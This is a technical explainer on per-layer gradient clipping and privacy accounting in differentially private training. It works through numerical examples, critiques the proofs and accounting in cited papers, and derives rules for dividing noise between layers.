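Suppose a layer's clipping threshold is the median gradient length, and 500 examples have gradients of length 1 in that layer while 501 have gradients of length 10, all pointing the same way. The median is 10, so clipping changes nothing and the sum is 5,510. If one of the longer gradients is removed, the median falls to 5.5, midway between 1 and 10, and clipping shortens the 500 remaining long gradients to that length. The sum falls to 3,250. One example has changed the sum by 2,260, but a method that treats the threshold as the sensitivity would add only enough noise to hide a change of 10. The noise level would also fall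 by nearly half, which gives an attacker further evidence that the example was removed.

Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam (2026), in *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism*, describe a federated method in which each client sets each layer's threshold to the exact median length of its own examples' gradients, then adds noise in proportion to that threshold. Their privacy proof is "conditioned on" the threshold, so it mistakenly treats the threshold as fixed even though it depends on the data the method is supposed to protect. They report that the adaptive method reaches the same accuracy at an ε of about 0.1 as a fixed threshold does at 0.4. The proof doesn't establish the 0.1 figure, so this result isn't evidence of better accuracy at an equal privacy guarantee.

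A threshold chosen before training and then held fixed doesn't cause this chain reaction, but the choice can still reveal information about the private data. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) takes its main threshold from the median gradient length in a short non-private run. If such a run uses the private data, the final ε doesn't cover what the threshold reveals. The same applies to trying several thresholds on private data and keeping the one that gives the most accurate model. McMahan, Andrew and colleagues say the privacy accounting should include this privacy loss, but Bu and colleagues note that most published experiments leave it out.

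Thresholds can be set using public data, which the privacy guarantee doesn't have to protect. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a survey, cites a method by Golatkar and colleagues that uses public data to estimate the 90th percentile of gradient lengths and adapts the clipping on private data accordingly. One could do the same for each layer. If the public data doesn't resemble the private data, the thresholds will be too high or too low and accuracy may suffer, but the guarantee will still hold. A schedule fixed in advance doesn't weaken the guarantee either. The survey describes one by Yu and colleagues that steadily lowers the threshold to half its starting value. Choosing such a schedule requires guessing how gradients will change, which Andrew and colleagues say is hard without prior knowledge of the task.

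### Bounding each layer without clipping gradients

Another approach is to build a network whose gradients never exceed a known length. *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (Béthune, Masséna and colleagues, 2024) does this with Lipschitz-constrained networks. A function is ℓ-Lipschitz if changing its input by some distance changes its output by at most ℓ times that distance. The method requires inputs of limited length, a loss function with a known Lipschitz constant, and layers whose weights cannot stretch their inputs by more than a set factor. After every training step, a projection brings the weights back within that limit. The projection causes no additional privacy loss because it uses only the noisy weights.

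In a fully connected layer, the length of one example's weight gradient is the length of the layer's input multiplied by the length of the gradient arriving from the layer above. The method therefore works forwards through the network to find the longest possible input to each layer, and backwards from the loss to find the longest possible incoming gradient. Multiplying these two lengths gives the layer's sensitivity for one example, and dividing that by the batch size gives the sensitivity of the average gradient.

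For example, suppose a network has two fully connected layers without bias terms, inputs of length at most 2, and a loss gradient of length at most 1. If neither the layers nor the activation function between them can stretch a vector, each layer's input has length at most 2 and its incoming gradient has length at most 1. Each layer's sensitivity is then 2 × 1 = 2, and the total is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8. The limit of 2 acts as each layer's threshold, but no gradient needs clipping because the network's design already guarantees the limit.

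The limit on stretching matters more in deeper networks. With ten such layers, each still has a sensitivity of 2, but if every layer could double the length of its input, each layer's sensitivity would be 1,024 and the noise would have to grow in proportion. If every layer had to halve the length of its input, the gradients would almost vanish. Béthune and colleagues therefore favour layers that preserve gradient length, though they acknowledge that this is hard to enforce in convolutional layers.

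These bounds describe the worst case. As a model improves, its actual gradients usually shrink while the noise stays the same. To reduce the noise, Béthune and colleagues sometimes clip the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output, using the private quantile method of Andrew and colleagues. This takes much less computation than clipping the gradient of every parameter, but it is still a form of clipping. Their reported values of ε assume random sampling, although they shuffled the data.

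*Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Stevens, Ngong and colleagues, 2022) obtains similar layer bounds without constraining the weights. The method clips each layer's input on the forward pass and its incoming gradient on the backward pass. In a fully connected layer, limits of 2 on the input and 0.5 on the incoming gradient would keep each example's weight gradient to a length of at most 1.

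The Lipschitz approach is harder to apply to transformers because standard attention, which combines information from different parts of a text or image, has no finite Lipschitz constant. *StraightDP* (2026) instead limits the length of the activations throughout a transformer, which keeps the inputs to attention within known bounds.

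## What does clipping each layer separately do to the gradient?

Flat clipping shortens an example's gradient without changing its direction. Per-layer clipping keeps the direction of each layer's part of the gradient, but it can change the parts' relative sizes, which changes the direction of the whole gradient.

For example, in a network with two layers of one parameter each, a flat threshold of 3 shortens the gradient (3, 4) to (1.8, 2.4). Equal layer thresholds with the same total sensitivity are 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 each, and they shorten the same gradient to (2.12, 2.12). Both results have length 3, but only the flat threshold keeps the second layer's gradient a third longer than the first's. The table adds two more gradients under the same thresholds.

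| Gradient | After flat clipping | After per-layer clipping | Turn caused by per-layer clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (1.8, 2.4) | (2.12, 2.12) | 8° |
| (2.8, 0.5) | (2.8, 0.5) | (2.12, 0.5) | 3° |
| (30, 3) | (2.99, 0.30) | (2.12, 2.12) | 39° |

At equal sensitivity, per-layer clipping never keeps more of a gradient's length than flat clipping. If every layer is within its threshold, the whole gradient has length at most C, so flat clipping doesn't change it either. But per-layer clipping can shorten a gradient that flat clipping leaves unchanged. For example, the gradient (2.8, 0.5) has length 2.84, which is within the flat threshold, but per-layer clipping cuts its first part.

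Per-layer clipping can still help when one layer's gradient is much longer than the others. Flat clipping shrinks the second layer's part of (30, 3) to almost nothing, while per-layer clipping leaves seven times as much signal there with the same noise. If the second layer needs a lot of training, the stronger signal may justify turning the gradient by 39°. Changing the proportions between layers isn't harmful in itself, and Adam does something similar in ordinary training. But Adam rescales the combined gradient of the whole batch, whereas per-layer clipping rescales each example's gradient differently, which also changes the examples' relative influence in each layer.

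The gradient can turn further when the network has more layers. Suppose a network has 75 layers with equal thresholds, every layer's gradient exceeds its threshold, and one layer's gradient is far longer than the rest. Clipping gives all 75 parts the same length, which can turn the whole gradient by about 83°. It can't turn by 90° or more, because clipping never reverses any part. A small enough step against one example's clipped gradient therefore still reduces the loss on that example. With either kind of clipping, a step against the sum of a batch's clipped gradients is not guaranteed to reduce the batch's total loss.

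### Flat clipping is not a special case

Per-layer clipping has a threshold for every layer. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the accuracy and efficiency of group-wise clipping in differentially private optimization* that no choice of these thresholds reproduces flat clipping, and that even well-tuned per-layer clipping can do worse than flat clipping.

Their printed proof contains a slip. It uses the gradients (3, 4) and (6, 0) with a flat threshold of 4, and treats the second as unclipped although its length is 6. The argument works with (3, 4) and (4, 0) and a threshold of 4.5. Flat clipping then shortens the first gradient to (2.7, 3.6) and leaves the second unchanged. To match the first result, per-layer clipping needs a threshold of exactly 2.7 in the first layer. To match the second, it needs a threshold of at least 4 in the same layer. No pair of thresholds does both. (The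 printed gradients also prove the theorem, because matching flat clipping would require a first-layer threshold of 2.4 for one and 4 for the other.)

The mismatch between per-layer and flat clipping is almost unavoidable in practice. When flat clipping shortens every gradient, per-layer clipping can reproduce the result only if each layer's share of the gradient length is the same for every example. Bu and colleagues derive a nearly identical condition for automatic clipping.

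Even if the layer thresholds are tuned perfectly at every step, the model might therefore be less accurate than one trained with the best flat threshold, though the theorem doesn't prove that it will be. Flat clipping can't reproduce per-layer clipping either, since no single threshold changes (3, 4) into (2.12, 2.12).

### A convergence bound that grows with the number of groups

Bu and colleagues also derive a bound on how well training converges when the parameters form M groups. Flat clipping has M = 1, and per-layer clipping has one group per layer. The bound applies to automatic clipping with equal thresholds. With a probability chosen in advance, at some point in a run of T steps the length of the average gradient falls below approximately

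A · M^(1/4) · (20ξ + √M/5) / T^(1/4)

A short average gradient means the model is near a point where gradient descent would settle. The number ξ limits how widely the examples' gradients scatter around their average. The quantity A covers everything that doesn't depend on M, including the starting loss, the noise multiplier, the batch size and the number of parameters.

The T^(1/4) in the denominator also appears in their bound for ordinary gradient descent, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. In private training this rate overstates the benefit of a longer run, because keeping ε fixed over more steps requires more noise, which raises A.

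With ξ = 1, the part of the bound that depends on M is 20.2 for flat clipping and about 64 for per-layer clipping with 75 layers. If the noise multiplier stayed the same, per-layer clipping would need about 100 times as many steps as flat clipping to reach the same bound.

Per-layer clipping would not necessarily train 100 times more slowly, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the gradient's remaining length. The true length could be far below that limit for both methods. Proving that per-layer clipping trains worse would require a lower limit for per-layer clipping that exceeds the upper limit for flat clipping, and the paper doesn't give one.

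Some of the growth with M also comes from a loose step in the proof. The proof limits a total across all the groups, then assumes that every group reaches that total at once, which is impossible with more than one group. The experimental results don't follow the bound closely either. When the team fine-tuned a large vision transformer on Food-101, a food-photo dataset, at ε = 2, accuracy was 77.9% with 147 groups and 76.7% with six, although the bound for 147 groups is more than twice as high. But in most of their image experiments, flat clipping did better than per-layer clipping.

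The proof also relies on two assumptions about how the examples' gradients scatter. One is that the squared scatter within each group is at most ξ²/M, which is the same limit for every layer, although real layers differ widely. If nearly all the scatter in a 75-layer network came from one layer, ξ would have to be almost nine times as large for per-layer clipping as for flat clipping. Comparing the two at the same ξ would then unfairly favor per-layer clipping.

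The other assumption is that the scatter is symmetric, meaning that a gradient is as likely to differ from the average by a given amount in one direction as in the opposite direction. If the scatter is asymmetric, clipping can reverse the sign of the sum. Suppose a model has one parameter, and four examples have gradients of 5, −1, −1 and −1, which sum to 2. Clipping with a threshold of 1 changes the 5 to 1, so the sum becomes −2 and the model moves the wrong way. A batch might look like this when the model already fits most examples well and fits a few badly.

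Bu and colleagues defend the symmetry assumption as common in analyses of gradient descent on small batches. Averaging over a batch tends to make scatter more symmetric, but private training clips each example's gradient before averaging, so averaging does little to support the assumption here. In an earlier paper, *On the Convergence of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2021), Bu, Wang and colleagues criticised another team's analysis for assuming symmetry, which they said "can be unrealistic".

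Xiao, Xiang and colleagues argue in *A Theory to Instruct Differentially-Private Learning via Clipping Bias Reduction* that the resulting bias is common in practical learning tasks and generally doesn't average out over many steps. They show that the scatter of the gradients before clipping limits the size of the bias, so they try to reduce the scatter, for instance by averaging each example's gradient over past steps before clipping it. This bias also occurs with flat clipping, but per-layer clipping can add to it by changing the relative sizes of the layers' gradients.

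### Layer gradients that shift during training

Thresholds that suit the gradients at the start of a run may distort them later, as gradients grow longer in some layers than in others. He and colleagues report evidence of this from their CIFAR-10 classifier and from fine-tuning a language model.

Suppose two layers have fixed thresholds of 1 each. Early in training, a typical gradient is (0.9, 0.9), and clipping doesn't change it. Later, a typical gradient is (4, 1). Clipping changes it to (1, 1), which rotates it by 31° and hides the fact that the slope is now much steeper in the first layer. Setting a higher threshold for the first layer from the start would avoid this, but it would also increase the noise in both layers during the early steps, when the higher threshold wasn't needed.

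Thresholds that track each layer's gradient length, such as those set by the private quantile estimates described earlier, can reduce this harm. Setting the thresholds in proportion to the new typical gradient, with the same total sensitivity, gives 1.37 and 0.34. Clipping then shortens (4, 1) to (1.37, 0.34) without changing its direction. This may be why adaptive thresholds closed the accuracy gap in the CIFAR-10 tests of He and colleagues.

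But adaptive thresholds follow the typical example, so they may distort the gradients of other examples more than fixed thresholds would. For instance, the adapted thresholds clip a gradient of (1, 4) to (1, 0.34), turning it by 57°, while the fixed thresholds would clip it to (1, 1), turning it by only 31°. Adapting the thresholds therefore helps most when each layer's share of the gradient length is similar across the examples in a batch.

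Bu and colleagues doubt that adapting the thresholds is worth the effort. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews at ε = 3, using automatic clipping with fixed, equal layer thresholds. After 30 passes over the data, accuracy was 92.6%, compared with 92.1% for the adaptive method of He and colleagues. This result counts against the view that fixed thresholds fail because they destroy the proportions between layers, since normalising every layer removes those proportions almost entirely. However, the two teams trained their models differently, and flat clipping also scored 1.7 points higher in Bu and colleagues' experiments than in He and colleagues'. Relative to flat clipping in the same team's experiments, the adaptive thresholds gained 0.8 points and the fixed ones lost about half a point.

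### Giving every example the same clipping factor

Per-layer clipping can also stop training before the model has fitted the data. Suppose two examples have gradients (3, 4) and (−2, −5), with one coordinate per layer, and each layer has a threshold of 1. The clipped gradients are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which cancel. The original sum is (1, −1), so the model could still improve, but only the noise changes its parameters. Flat clipping with the same total sensitivity gives a sum of about (0.32, −0.18), which points in roughly the same direction as the original sum.

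Bu and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result. They assume that training uses the whole dataset at every step and takes infinitely small steps, and that the network is flexible enough that no example's gradient is a combination of the others'. Flat clipping multiplies each example's whole gradient by a positive number, so it can't make these gradients cancel, and if the loss settles, it settles at zero. Per-layer clipping can make them cancel one layer at a time, as in the example, so the loss may settle above zero. With either method, the loss may rise temporarily.

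This happens because each example's gradient is multiplied by its own clipping factor. Bu and colleagues call this local clipping and propose a global alternative, in which all the examples share one factor in each layer. For layer k, the engineer chooses a second limit Z_k, higher than the clipping limit C_k. The method multiplies an example's gradient in that layer by C_k/Z_k if its length is at most Z_k, and discards it otherwise.

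With C_k = 2.12 and Z_k = 4.5 in both layers, (3, 4) becomes (1.41, 1.89), which has the original direction. With Z_k = 3.5, the method drops the second part and leaves (1.82, 0), which is 53° away from the original direction. The limits Z_k must therefore be high enough that the method rarely drops anything. If it drops nothing, the clipped sum is the true sum with each layer rescaled, much as if each layer had its own learning rate. Under the same idealised conditions, the loss then falls steadily to zero.

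Z_k must not depend on the private data. In the flat version of their algorithm, Bu and colleagues compute the shared factor from the longest gradient in the batch, which breaks the privacy guarantee for the same reason as clipping at an exact median. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a batch has 1,000 gradients of length 1 and one of length 100, all pointing the same way. Removing the long one raises the length of the clipped sum from 11 to 1,000. They overlook this in their privacy proof. Their layer-wise version and their code use a fixed limit instead, so one example can change a layer's sum by at most C_k.

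Global clipping weakens the signal even when the limits are fixed. If every gradient in a layer has length 1, local clipping with C_k = 1 leaves them unchanged. Global clipping with Z_k = 10 shortens them to 0.1 while the noise stays the same. This makes the signal-to-noise ratio ten times lower, the same as raising the ordinary threshold to 10.

The convergence theory doesn't capture this drawback because it assumes infinitely small steps, for which the noise averages out completely. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that noise affects training with steps of ordinary size, and that private training usually stops before it converges. On CIFAR-10, at a reported ε of 1.96, global clipping reached 46.0% accuracy and local clipping 48.8%. Global clipping's benefit was better calibration. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.5 percentage points, compared with 26 for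 local clipping.

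## How is privacy counted when layers are treated separately?

A per-layer method has a threshold C_k and a noise level σ_k for every layer, but the guarantee has to cover the whole model with one ε. The condition for equal privacy loss from Tan and colleagues connects the two, with σ as the noise multiplier of the equivalent whole-model release:

Σ_k C_k²/σ_k² ≤ 1/σ²

An engineer can choose a target σ and find layer noise that satisfies the condition, or calculate the true multiplier from the noise a method already uses. Either way, C_k and σ_k must describe the same quantity, which here is the sum over the batch. If a method adds noise to the average instead, the engineer must first multiply the noise's standard deviation by the expected batch size.

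### Turning the layers into one release

McMahan, Andrew and colleagues derive the condition by rescaling. Divide each layer's clipped sum by that layer's σ_k, and then add noise of standard deviation 1 to every coordinate of the model. One example can change the rescaled sum for layer k by at most C_k/σ_k, so it can change all the layers together by at most

S = √(Σ_k C_k²/σ_k²)

This is an ordinary Gaussian release with sensitivity S and noise of standard deviation 1, so its noise multiplier is 1/S. Multiplying each layer by its σ_k restores the original scale and gives the layer noise of standard deviation σ_k. This rescaling uses only public numbers, so it doesn't change the privacy guarantee. Requiring 1/S to be at least σ gives the condition above.

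The result is exact for per-layer clipping because an example whose gradient reaches every threshold at once changes the rescaled sum by S. Joint clipping rules out some of those gradients, so it can use less noise.

With flat clipping, any one layer's part of a gradient can have the full length C, so the true multiplier is the lowest layer noise divided by C. If a model has C = 1, noise of 10 in fifteen layers and noise of 0.5 in the sixteenth, its multiplier is 0.5, the same as if every layer had noise of 0.5. The extra noise in the other fifteen layers reduces accuracy without improving the privacy guarantee.

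### Adding Rényi divergences

The condition also follows from Rényi differential privacy, which Mironov introduced in *Rényi Differential Privacy* (2017). Let P and Q be the distributions of a procedure's output with and without one example. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_{x∼Q}[(P(x)/Q(x))^α]

The Rényi divergence of order α measures how far apart two distributions, P and Q, are. Higher orders give more weight to rare outputs that are much more likely under P than under Q. As α goes to infinity, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio of an output's probability under P to its probability under Q, which is the ε of a guarantee with δ = 0. The Rényi loss of a procedure at order α is the largest divergence over all pairs of neighbouring datasets.

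If a release has Gaussian noise of standard deviation s and one example shifts it by a distance μ, the divergence is αμ²/(2s²). With independent noise in each layer, the probability density of the whole output is the product of the layers' densities. The expectation in the formula then splits into a product as well, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Since one example can shift layer k by at most C_k, the total loss is

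(α/2) · Σ_k C_k²/σ_k²

A single Gaussian release with noise multiplier σ has a privacy loss of α/(2σ²) at order α. The combined loss of the layers is at most this at every order if and only if the condition holds.

Because the losses add, each layer accounts for a definite part of the total. Tan and colleagues define the budget share of layer k as

p_k = σ² · C_k²/σ_k²

The shares add up to 1 when the layers use the whole budget. A layer with share p_k needs noise σ_k = σC_k/√p_k, so halving its noise quadruples its share. Any positive shares that add up to 1 give the same guarantee.

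### A model with sixteen layers

Suppose a model has 16 layers, each with a threshold of 1/4, and the target is σ = 1. The total sensitivity is √(16 × 1/16) = 1. With equal shares of 1/16, each layer needs noise of

1 × (1/4) / √(1/16) = 1

This is the same noise that whole-model training would use with C = 1, so dividing the model into layers doesn't by itself reduce the noise.

When all 16 layers are released, each with a sensitivity of 1/4 and noise of 1/4, the true multiplier is 1/4. Each layer adds (1/4)²/(1/4)² = 1 to the sum in the condition, so the sum is 16. The multiplier would be 1 if the engineer released one layer and kept the other fifteen secret. The Rényi loss of the full Gaussian release is 8α, sixteen times the α/2 that a multiplier of 1 would give.

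To see what this does to ε, one can use a conversion that Mironov proves. A procedure with Rényi loss R at order α satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

ε = R + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

The formula holds for every order, so an accountant computes ε at many orders and keeps the lowest. The table shows the result for a single release at δ = 10⁻⁵, with every example in the batch.

| Noise in each layer | Multiplier for one layer alone | Multiplier for all 16 layers | Rényi loss | ε |
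|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | α/2 | 5.3 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 8α | 27.2 |

An attacker can exploit the lower noise by combining evidence from different layers. Suppose the attacker knows every other example in the batch and that the target's clipped gradient has length 1/4 in every layer. In each layer, the attacker subtracts the other examples' contributions and measures what remains along the direction of the target's gradient. The measurement is centred on 1/4 if the target was in the batch and on 0 if not.

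With noise of 1/4, an attacker who uses one layer guesses correctly 69% of the time, assuming both cases are equally likely beforehand. Adding the measurements from all 16 layers gives a total centred on 4 or 0. Because the independent noises partly cancel, the noise in that total has a standard deviation of only 1, and the attacker guesses correctly 98% of the time. With noise of 1 in each layer, an attacker who combines all 16 layers guesses correctly only 69% of the time.

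He and colleagues used equal shares when they fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on a machine with 16 processors. The model was too large for one processor, so each held a piece of it and clipped that piece's gradients at 0.00001. With 16 equal shares, the noise on each piece is 4σ times its threshold. Each processor can calculate this noise from its threshold and the number of pieces, so they don't need to exchange gradient lengths.

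### Why the layers don't count in parallel

A rule called parallel composition sometimes lets several releases count as one. If 16 hospitals each publish a private statistic about their own patients, and no patient attends two hospitals, then removing one patient changes only one statistic. The total privacy loss is therefore the largest of the 16 losses, not their sum.

Parallel composition requires the releases to use disjoint sets of records. Every example produces a gradient in every layer, so removing one example changes all 16 releases. In the table with a row for each example and a column for each parameter, a layer is a group of columns that includes every row, so the layers don't split the records into the separate groups of rows that the rule requires. Applying the rule anyway to the 16-layer model with noise of 1/4 would give ε = 5.3, when the calculation for the combined release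 gives 27.2.

One could make parallel composition valid by assigning each person to one layer in advance and using their data only there. Noise of 1/4 would then be enough for a multiplier of 1. But each layer would learn from about a sixteenth of the data, so its signal would be sixteen times weaker while its noise would be only four times lower.

### Adding a separate ε for each layer

Another approach is to calculate an ε for each layer and add up the results. This is valid, but it greatly overstates the privacy loss. In the 16-layer model with noise of 1, each layer alone has a noise multiplier of 4. The layers' values of δ also add up, so each layer gets a sixteenth of 10⁻⁵. This gives each layer an ε of 1.37. The sum is 21.9, compared with 5.3 when the accountant combines the layers first.

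The difference arises mainly because a Gaussian release has a different ε for every δ, and keeping only one of these pairs for each layer discards the rest of the curve. The formula for converting Rényi loss to ε also includes the term ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), an allowance for rare outputs that reveal much more than usual. Adding separate values of ε includes this allowance 16 times, whereas adding the Rényi losses and converting the total includes it once.

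Guaranteeing ε = 5.3 with the naive sum would require raising the noise in each layer from 1 to about 4.1. A comparison between two methods can therefore mislead if only one uses this looser count, because that method will add more noise than the guarantee requires. The other method's better accuracy may then come from the accounting.

A layer's ε is not proportional to its share of the privacy budget. If a layer with a quarter of the budget were the only one released, its ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ would be 2.5, nearly half of the whole model's 5.3.

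### One batch for all the layers

Including each example in the batch with a small probability q lowers the privacy loss of a step. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019) show in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* how to calculate the reduced loss when the noise is equal on every coordinate. When layers have unequal noise, the rescaling described above makes it equal, so the same calculation applies.

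Their argument reduces the whole model to one dimension. Whatever the number of layers, one example adds a single vector to the rescaled sum. Rotating the axes so that this vector lies along the first one leaves every other coordinate with the same distribution whether or not the example is present. With the sensitivity scaled to 1, the calculation then only has to compare two distributions:

- without the example, N(0, σ²)
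- with the example, (1 − q)·N(0, σ²) + q·N(1, σ²)

For orders that are whole numbers, the Rényi loss of one step is

1/(α − 1) · ln Σ_j (α choose j) · (1 − q)^(α−j) · q^j · e^((j² − j)/(2σ²))

with j running from 0 to α. At order 2 this simplifies to ln(1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1)). With σ = 1 and q = 0.01, the loss is 0.00017, whereas the same release without sampling would have a loss of 1.

All the layers use the same batch, so the accountant must combine them before it applies this formula. Applying the formula to each layer and adding the results would treat each layer as if it had drawn its own batch. For the 16-layer model with σ = 1 and q = 0.01, that gives an order-2 loss of 0.00010, about 40% too low. With more noise, at σ = 4, the sum is only 3% too low at the same order.

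Counting each layer separately underestimates the privacy loss because all the layers' outputs are computed from the same secret batch. If one layer's output suggests to an attacker that an example was in the batch, it suggests the same for every other layer, and sampling no longer hides the example there. Mironov's rule for adding privacy losses lets a release depend on earlier outputs, but each release must stay within its own privacy limit whatever those outputs were. A second layer's output computed from the same secret batch doesn't meet this condition.

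Sampling also makes the privacy loss grow much more when the noise is underestimated. Without sampling, noise of 1/4 in each layer multiplies the Rényi loss by 16. With a sampling rate of q = 0.01, it raises the order-2 loss of one step from 0.00017 to 6.8, a factor of about 40,000. The factor differs between orders, so ε doesn't grow by the same amount, but a small sampling rate can't make up for a noise multiplier this low.

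McMahan, Andrew and colleagues designed the privacy ledger, a record-keeping system that keeps these steps in the right order. The training software records each draw of a batch, along with the threshold and noise of every sum it computes from that batch. The accountant later merges all the sums from one draw into a single release and applies the sampling formula to it. Besides gradients, the sums can include accuracy measurements and other statistics, since these also use the private examples. If researchers later prove a tighter bound, the engineer can reprocess the same ledger without retraining the model.

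TensorFlow's *Source code for dp_accounting.rdp.rdp_privacy_accountant* (2021) contains the same merging rule. For Gaussian releases on the same data with multipliers m_1, m_2, …, where m_k = σ_k/C_k, it computes the combined multiplier as (Σ_k 1/m_k²)^(−1/2).

### Training steps and federated rounds

Each training step draws a new batch and fresh noise, so the privacy accountant can add the Rényi losses across steps. It keeps a separate total for each Rényi order and converts to ε once, at the end.

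Suppose the 16-layer model trains for 1,000 steps with σ = 1, q = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At order 8, the formula gives a loss of 0.00089 per step, or 0.89 for the run. Mironov's conversion adds ln(100,000)/7 ≈ 1.64, for a total ε of about 2.5. No other whole-number order gives a lower result. TensorFlow's accountant uses a tighter conversion,

ε = R + ln(1 − 1/α) − ln(δα)/(α − 1)

which brings ε down to 2.1 for exactly the same training run. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs of both conversions. A fair comparison between two papers should therefore use the same conversion for both.

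Once the accountant has computed the combined multiplier, the rest of the calculation doesn't use the number of layers. The division of noise between layers can change from step to step, as long as every step satisfies the condition with the same σ.

Simple addition over steps requires independent noise at each step. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms* (2026) describes some newer methods that deliberately correlate the noise. They add more noise at each step, but much of it cancels over the run. Because the noise is correlated, these methods need an accountant that treats the steps jointly.

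In private federated averaging, the server picks users once per round, and each picked user contributes to every layer. The accountant therefore combines the layers, applies the sampling formula with the probability that the server picks a given user, and adds the losses over rounds. The table gives some totals from McMahan and colleagues' language-model paper, calculated for a million users, σ = 1 and δ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

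| Expected users per round | ε after 1 round | ε after 1,000 rounds | ε after 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 8.13 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 3.06 | 187 |

With 1,000 users per round, the first thousand rounds hardly raise ε, because most of ε comes from the allowance for rare outputs. Choosing 10,000 users per round makes the averaged update less noisy, but each user takes part ten times as often, and the privacy loss becomes very large over a long run.

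### A layer without noise

If σ_k is zero in a layer that trains on private data and becomes public, the term C_k²/σ_k² is infinite, and no amount of noise in the other layers can compensate. TensorFlow's accountant returns an infinite privacy loss when the noise multiplier is zero.

The infinite loss reflects a real attack. An attacker who knows the other examples can calculate every exact sum the layer could produce without the target. If the published sum matches none of them, the target must have been in the batch. A finite Rényi loss would require every output that can occur with the target to be possible without it.

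Sampling doesn't help much either. Such a method can satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy only if δ is at least the probability that the target example is ever in a batch, assuming the example's gradient isn't zero. With a sampling rate of q = 0.01, that probability is 1% after one step and 63% after 100 steps, but δ should be far below one divided by the number of examples.

A layer frozen at weights trained on public data adds nothing to the privacy loss, because the private examples never change it and its C_k is therefore zero. Whether a layer is frozen matters for methods such as LaDP-FL, which adds noise only to selected layers.

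### Noise levels computed from private data

The derivation assumes that the noise levels σ_k are fixed independently of the data. A method that calculates them from private gradients can break the privacy guarantee even if it satisfies the condition at every step.

Consider a model with two layers, each with a threshold of 1, and σ = 1. The first layer has 10,000 parameters. The method uses the unclipped gradients in each batch to set each layer's share of the budget. In one batch the shares are equal, so the first layer's noise is 1/√0.5 ≈ 1.41. If one example with a very long gradient were removed from that batch, the first layer's share would be 0.45 and its noise 1.49. The second layer would receive the remaining 0.55, so the condition holds in both cases.

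An attacker who knows the other examples can subtract their gradients and measure the spread of the remaining 10,000 values. This lets the attacker estimate the standard deviation of the noise to within about 0.7%. Because the two noise levels differ by more than 5%, the attacker can tell almost with certainty whether the example was present, even though each noise level would have been adequate if it had been fixed in advance. The estimate is more precise with more parameters, so this leak is worse in larger layers.

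Noise levels can safely depend on public facts such as layer sizes, or on the noisy gradients from earlier steps. Mironov's rule covers the second case because those gradients are already differentially private, provided every step still satisfies the condition for a σ fixed beforehand. Noise levels can also depend on a measurement of the current batch if the method adds noise to that measurement and counts it as another release, as He and colleagues do with the counts that set their thresholds. Tuning noise levels through experiments on private data uses some of the privacy budget, as tuning thresholds does.

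## How should noise be divided between layers?

For any set of thresholds, many combinations of layer noise give the same guarantee. Tan and colleagues treat the choice between them as an optimisation problem, in which the engineer picks a quantity and finds the layer noise that minimises it while keeping Σ_k C_k²/σ_k² at or below 1/σ². They show that several rules of thumb already solve such a problem, each for a different quantity.

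### Five rules

The five rules all follow from one formula. Suppose each layer k has a weight w_k, the harm done per unit of noise variance in that layer, and the engineer minimises Σ_k w_kσ_k². Layer k's budget share p_k is then proportional to C_k√w_k, and its noise is σ_k = σC_k/√p_k as before. In the table, D_k is the number of parameters in layer k, D is the number in the whole network, and K is the number of layers.

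| Rule | Weight w_k | Budget share p_k | Noise variance σ_k² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | C_k² | C_k² / ΣC_i² | σ² · ΣC_i² |
| Equal shares | 1/C_k² | 1/K | σ² · K · C_k² |
| Size-adjusted | D_k²/C_k² | D_k/D | σ² · C_k² · D/D_k |
| Least total noise | D_k | C_k√D_k / ΣC_i√D_i | σ² · C_k · ΣC_i√D_i / √D_k |
| "SNR-consistent" | D_k/C_k² | √D_k / Σ√D_i | σ² · C_k² · Σ√D_i / √D_k |

Uniform noise spends most of the budget on layers with high thresholds. (Tan and colleagues give uniform noise a different objective, the spread between the layers' variances. But that spread is zero for any uniform noise, however high, so it doesn't determine the level. The weight C_k² does.)

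With equal shares, a layer's noise depends only on its own threshold and the number of layers. This suited He and colleagues' GPT-3 experiment, but it doesn't adjust for layer size. McMahan, Andrew and colleagues proposed the size-adjusted rule as an alternative. It makes the noise on each parameter in layer k proportional to C_k/√D_k, the maximum root-mean-square entry of a clipped gradient in that layer.

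The least-total-noise rule minimises the expected squared length of the whole noise vector. Tan and colleagues reject it in favour of their own "SNR-consistent" rule, named after the signal-to-noise ratio. Under their rule, a layer's share grows with the square root of its size, halfway between ignoring size and compensating for it fully.

### Deriving the least total noise

Noise of variance σ_k² on each of D_k parameters has an expected squared length of D_kσ_k², so the total to minimise is Σ_k D_kσ_k². The derivation uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any numbers a_k and b_k,

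(Σ a_k²)(Σ b_k²) ≥ (Σ a_kb_k)²

with equality only when the a_k are proportional to the b_k. Setting a_k = σ_k√D_k and b_k = C_k/σ_k makes the noise levels cancel on the right:

(Σ D_kσ_k²)(Σ C_k²/σ_k²) ≥ (Σ C_k√D_k)²

The first factor is the total noise. The privacy condition keeps the second at or below 1/σ², so

Σ D_kσ_k² ≥ σ² · (Σ C_k√D_k)²

No allocation with this guarantee can add less noise. To reach the limit, a_k must be proportional to b_k, which means σ_k√D_k = λC_k/σ_k for some constant λ, or σ_k² = λC_k/√D_k. Putting this into the privacy condition, with the whole budget spent, gives

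(1/λ) · Σ C_k√D_k = 1/σ²

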